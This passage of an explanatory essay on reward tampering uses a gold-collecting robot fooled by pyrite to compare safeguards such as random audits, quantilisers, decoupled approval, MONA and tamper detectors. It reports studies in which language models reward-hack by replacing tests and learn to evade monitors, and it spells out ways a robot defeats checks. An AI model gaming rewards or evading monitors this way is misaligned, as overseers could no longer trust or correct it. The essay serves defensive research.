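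But the robot still has to observe what the person does, and it can get stuck in a place where its observations are wrong. Suppose that glare in a pyrite pit distorts the camera image, so that when the geologist waves the robot away, it sees her beckoning. The robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers the pit or the seam, and assumes that her signals match her wishes 90% of the time. Three false beckonings raise the odds to 729 to 1 in favour of the pit. If nothing she does at the seam reveals what she thinks of the pit, going there won't correct the mistake, and the robot will stay in the pit because it believes she wants it there.

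Whether this is wireheading depends on the definition, since the robot hasn't touched its camera. But it is in the same position as a robot that has found a state with a corrupt reward and prefers to stay there.

One reply is that the robot got into trouble only because it could go where the geologist couldn't send it, so it should have no more freedom of movement than she has. This restriction would help in some cases, but the robot could still roll into the pit by accident, and then it would need only the ability to stay there. The same problem would arise without a faulty camera if the robot mistook an automatic signal for the geologist, or if the geologist were drunk.

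The robot could be designed to allow for the chance that it is seeing wrongly. Everitt and Hutter point out that the usual assumption, that people tend to choose what serves their goals, doesn't describe tampered data. The designer has to supply a better assumption, because the robot never observes the true goal and so can't check. If the designer builds in a 10% chance that the pit reverses every signal, three beckonings raise the odds to only about 9 to 1, and further beckonings hardly change them. The robot is less certain, but it still stays. It would need evidence about the pit from somewhere else, and even that could fail if several places distorted her signals in the same way.

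Another way to protect the evidence is to judge outcomes by a standard the robot can't influence. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another, so that the robot gains nothing by changing the geologist's mind. Everitt and Hutter describe a design in which the robot predicts what reward function she would have given it if it had followed a harmless fixed routine, such as going to her and standing still. It then acts to maximise that function. The robot can learn from experience how she reacts, so the designer doesn't have to specify how her behaviour relates to her wishes. But if she noticed the tinted pyrite only because the robot had brought her a bin full of it, the robot might ignore her correction, because she wouldn't have made it if the robot had stood still.

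## Making the detector harder to fool

If defining gold in the robot's model proves too hard, the designer can keep the reward signal and make it harder to earn without gold. The detector can still give some false readings, as long as the original pyrite bed's rate falls from 9 readings an hour to below the seam's 2.94, and every other shortcut the robot can learn also yields less than the seam.

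### A second test

Gold has a density of about 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and pyrite about 5. The robot could weigh each lump, estimate its volume, and get a reading only if the lump passes both the detector and the density test. Suppose every nugget passes the density test, but so do 5% of pyrite pieces, because the robot sometimes misjudges the volume. If these errors are independent of the detector's, 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of pyrite pieces pass both tests. The pyrite bed then yields 0.45 readings an hour, so the robot stays at the seam.

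The multiplication is valid only if density errors are as common among the pieces that set off the detector as among the rest. That may be true of the pieces the designer tested but not of those the robot learns to look for. In the earlier example, wet pyrite set off the detector 60% of the time, and water could also spoil the density test. A piece of pyrite with a volume of 0.2 cubic centimetres weighs about 1 gram and a gold nugget of that size about 3.9 grams, so 3 grams of water in the weighing pan would make the pyrite seem about as heavy as the nugget. If wet pyrite passes the density test 40% of the time for this reason, 24% of it passes both tests, and wet ground yields 7.2 readings an hour.

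Even if the two tests' errors are independent across the whole bed, about 1.5% of the pieces pass both. If those pieces pass every time and are recognisable, as the tinted ones were, the robot can learn to pick them out and so defeat the tests. The density test makes this search longer but doesn't prevent it. To match the seam, the robot would have to look over 196 pieces an hour, whereas 59 an hour were enough to find the tinted pyrite it needed with the improved detector alone.

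In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also found that it mattered whether errors followed a pattern. They trained a small language model on programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own. A monitor checked for this cheating and reduced the reward when it found any. The researchers made some artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct verdicts. Other monitors were realistic, such as a larger language model that read the answers.

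The artificial monitors did at least as well as the realistic ones at preventing cheating and improving real programming performance, even when the realistic ones had been equally or more accurate before training. As in the earlier experiments with planted errors, the model could learn to exploit only the errors that followed a pattern. Most runs under the realistic monitors still ended in cheating, and the models solved roughly as many problems as they had before training.

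Wong and colleagues estimate that, with the artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The gold robot's designer likewise needs to make the expected reward higher for collecting gold than for collecting pyrite. Including easier problems in training also reduced cheating, much as the robot would have less reason to collect pyrite if gold were easier to find.

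*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares repairs that each remove the same number of errors from a checker. The resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy.

A density test would stop the robot from using the coil alone, since there would be nothing in the weighing pan. It would not stop the robot from rewriting the counter, or from testing the same real nugget every minute, because the nugget passes both tests.

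### Random laboratory assays

A chemical assay is too slow for every lump, but a laboratory could check some of them at random. Suppose it checks a fraction p of the readings and deducts L readings for each fake it finds. A fake reading is then worth 1 − pL on average, so the pyrite bed yields

9(1 − pL) readings an hour

This falls below the seam's 2.94 once pL exceeds about 0.67. If the laboratory checks 10% of readings, a penalty of 6.8 brings the pyrite bed down to 2.88.

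That penalty would be too small for the stones coated with gold dust, which yield 12 readings an hour without assays and would still yield a net 3.84 with them. But if the designer sets L to 1/p, which is 10 here, a fake reading is worth nothing on average, no matter how fast the robot can produce them. The designer can set this penalty without knowing about the gold dust or the coppery tint.

But individual hours vary widely around the average. At 9 readings an hour, the laboratory would check none of them in about 39% of hours, and in those hours the pyrite bed would look as rewarding as before. If the laboratory is slow, a deduction could also arrive after the robot has moved to the seam, and it would then count against the seam.

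In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested random checks in the programming environment that Wong and colleagues had built. Each check ran the problem's real test suite, which served as the assay. The model cheated in about a quarter of its answers before training. It received a reward of 3.5 for an answer that passed the weak tests, 0.5 for a well-formed answer that failed them, and −2.5 for a cheat that the real tests caught. When the researchers checked a random third of the passing answers, the model cheated in 46% to 56% of its answers late in training.

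In the robot's terms, getting caught lowered an answer's reward by 6, twice the 3 it gained by passing, so L was 2 and pL was about 0.66. A cheat therefore kept about a third of its advantage over an honest failure, which may partly explain why random checks didn't work. With the same penalty and the same limit on the number of checks, Li and colleagues succeeded by first checking the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many checks in total as random checking used.

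With this learning algorithm, a cheat gets the biggest boost when few other attempts at the same problem pass, so catching cheats on those problems helps most. The gold robot's simple rule doesn't compare attempts, so its designer can't copy this method directly.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used larger penalties to make up for infrequent checks in the arithmetic environment from *Countdown-Code*. They checked 28% of the passing answers and raised the penalty until the average reward for cheating was the same as if they had checked them all, which changed the reward for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94. Cheating fell, but the models ended up 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with the targeted checks. Checking every passing answer gave an accuracy within about two points of the targeted checks. The large, rare penalties therefore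 did harm that the average reward doesn't reflect, and a penalty of 10 for the gold robot could do similar harm.

All of this assumes that the assay is accurate and that the robot can't influence it. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption about their stronger check. If the robot knew which lumps the laboratory would test, it could submit gold for those and pyrite for the rest. It could also swap a sample on the way to the laboratory. Because the deduction goes through the same counter as the readings, a robot that can rewrite the counter can cancel the deduction.

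The nugget that the robot tests every minute would pass the assay. If the laboratory keeps whatever it tests, the robot will lose the nugget after ten readings on average. That is better than nearly 60 readings an hour, but the robot still receives ten times the reward the designer intended for the nugget.

### Choosing at random among good options

A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from all the options that score well enough, instead of choosing the one with the highest score. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to their model of corrupt reward. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one from the list at random and stays there.

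To guarantee a result, they assume that at most q of the n states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. More exactly, for every δ between 0 and 1, no more than a share δ of the states have a reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)n states then make the list, of which at most q are corrupt. The agent's average true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n))

Raising δ removes mediocre states from the list but makes any corrupt ones a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

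average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Suppose one of a thousand patches of ground is misleading. The threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 32 patches are on the list. The robot has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the misleading one, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. With ten patches, two of them misleading, the limit on average regret rises to 0.69. This guarantee is much weaker, but still better than the regret of 0.9 that an agent could have if it settled on the patch that seemed best.

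Quantilisation works only if good options outnumber bad ones. If the robot has forty good places to dig and one place where it can use the coil, it will choose the coil about 2% of the time. But if it has one gold seam and twenty pyrite beds that all score above the threshold, it will choose pyrite about 95% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues tried it in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

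| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in every case because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did far better when there were four good tiles, although its results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks to it.

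The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but when the grid had one good tile, that threshold produced the quantiliser's worst result, 0.049. The guarantee doesn't apply in that case because high rewards aren't common. But choosing between the good tile and the corrupt one with equal probability would have given about 0.45, so the scarcity of good tiles doesn't fully explain the result.

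A real robot can rarely stay in one rewarding state, so the agent has to choose between whole policies. Choosing randomly among high-scoring policies could be useless if they all led to the same pyrite bed. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies to get their reward from different states, but their procedure is far too slow to use because it has to evaluate every possible fixed policy.

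*Embedded Agency* raises further objections to a version in which the agent, a quantiliser, picks from a range of actions the designer trusts. It is unclear where the designer would get this range or how to set an acceptable level of risk. Making the agent more selective seems to improve its performance until it suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilisers.

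*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) finds a similar benefit from randomness in a method designed to protect private data. A system generates n answers, adds random noise to their scores, and uses the noisy scores to pick one. If the scoring errors are normally distributed with spread σᵣ, the expected error of the chosen answer grows without limit as n increases when there is no noise. With noise of scale σ, it levels off at σᵣ²/σ, which is 0.5 if σᵣ is 1 and σ is 2. More noise lowers this limit but makes the choice depend less on quality. The result may not apply to errors like those on tinted pyrite, which are large but confined to one kind of object.

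### Learning about a place from somewhere else

A quantiliser doesn't find out which patches are misleading, because it still learns about each patch only while standing on it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent receives information about a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in.

Suppose a geologist radios the robot her assessment of two patches of ground, and at most one of the patches distorts what the robot hears while it is there. If the robot hears the same report on each patch, that the north is worthless and the south is rich, the report must be true, because it could be false only if both patches distorted what the robot heard.

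Now suppose the robot can get reports only about the patch it is standing on, and gets a bad report in the north and a good one in the south. Both reports could be true. Both patches could also be worthless, with the southern report wrong, or both could be rich, with the northern report wrong. The robot can rule out only the case where the north is rich and the south is worthless.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the cross-checking conditions described earlier, an agent that aims for true reward will eventually have an average regret of zero. They think occasional careful evaluations by a person could realistically meet those conditions, as could stories from which an agent learns what people value. Learning from a person's actions is less reliable because the agent mostly learns about places the person can reach from where they both are, which was the problem in the pyrite pit.

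The guarantee covers only errors that depend on where the robot is when it receives the information. If the geologist mistakes tinted pyrite for gold everywhere, her reports will all agree and all be wrong.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same separation to actions. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that already accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, then uses that score to adjust only the probability of the scored action.

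Suppose the gold robot can either dig or flip a switch that adds 10 to any score it receives. The geologist gives digging a score of 1 and flipping the switch a score of 0. If the robot learns from scores for the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for digging and 10 for flipping the switch, so it learns to flip the switch.

With decoupled approval, a robot that flips the switch 10% of the time raises the average score by 1, whichever action it asks about. Digging then averages 2 and flipping the switch averages 1. If the robot flipped the switch half the time, the averages would be 6 and 5. Digging always stays ahead by 1, so training makes digging more likely.

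The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every action. The robot could still learn to flip the switch if flipping it raised only the scores for questions about the switch. If tampering replaced every score with the same number, the robot would learn nothing about what the geologist preferred. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

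They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. These results are for agents that adjust their policy directly, apart from the ordinary agent and the one with secure reward, which use a form of Q-learning:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
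| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its tampering (6%) was presumably accidental. Switching to approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed the remaining excess tampering. In a Q-learning version, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

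The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and a geologist is unlikely to be that accurate. Training also took about 100 million steps, so at one judgement per second she would need more than three years without a break. She would also have to judge actions the robot had not taken, without seeing their results.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks, because training rewarded each action separately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds on this effect with a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

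The agent maximises only the immediate reward for its next action plus an approval score, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful that action will be later. For example, walking to the seam produces no reading, so a robot that maximised only its next reading would have no reason to go. With a geologist as the overseer, the robot is rewarded for the walk because the geologist predicts that it will be useful.

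The gold foil takes an hour to fit and then produces 540 readings. If each step lasts an hour, the robot gets no readings while fitting the foil, and the later readings don't count towards the decision to fit it. The robot therefore has no reason to fit the foil unless the geologist approves. But if a single step covers the whole shift, fitting the foil and collecting the readings are part of the same action, and the method offers no protection. It also can't prevent a trick that produces readings immediately, such as switching on the coil.

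Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a two-block version of Armstrong's world with the camera and the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed both blocks in, while one that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single block, as intended. The researchers calculated the second agent's approval scores from the desired behaviour. When they added noise to these scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but it could still do well without blocking the camera.

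In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, its observed reward was lower but its programs were better. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. They say this probably affected how it learned.

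The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. When approval in a loan-application task depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the model learned to influence those decisions, and the reward hacking returned.

The geologist would therefore have to judge a plan by whether it made sense to her, not by how many readings it later produced. This limits the robot to plans she understands, so it might never learn an unusual but excellent way to dig. The robot would still gain by misleading her about the action she was judging. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

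### Watching for sudden jumps

A designer can also look for signs of tampering in the sensor data. As the robot brings a lump towards the detector, the raw signal should rise smoothly. If the robot switches on a coil or damages the detector, the signal may jump. A program could flag such jumps without knowing what the robot had done.

Sudden changes are also common in normal operation. The forces on a robot's gripper change abruptly when it touches a stone, and the image from a camera pointed at a television changes completely whenever the scene does. The designer can avoid some false alarms by checking a quantity that should change smoothly, such as the arm's position instead of its speed. A capable robot could still defeat the check by slowly turning up the coil's current. The check would also miss coated stones and pyrite, because the robot brings them to the detector just as it brings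 gold.

Deducting reward for every alarm could teach the robot to tamper more smoothly. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a neural network to detect tampering. The network flagged every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they used the network's output to reduce a second agent's reward, that agent eventually learned to tamper without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes. It tampered in 84% of episodes overall, slightly more than the first agent.

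They suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. The gold robot's designer could similarly leave the alarms out of the reward and bring the robot in for inspection when one goes off. Training would then not directly teach the robot to avoid setting off the alarms, but a robot that planned ahead might still avoid them if an inspection would mean fewer readings.
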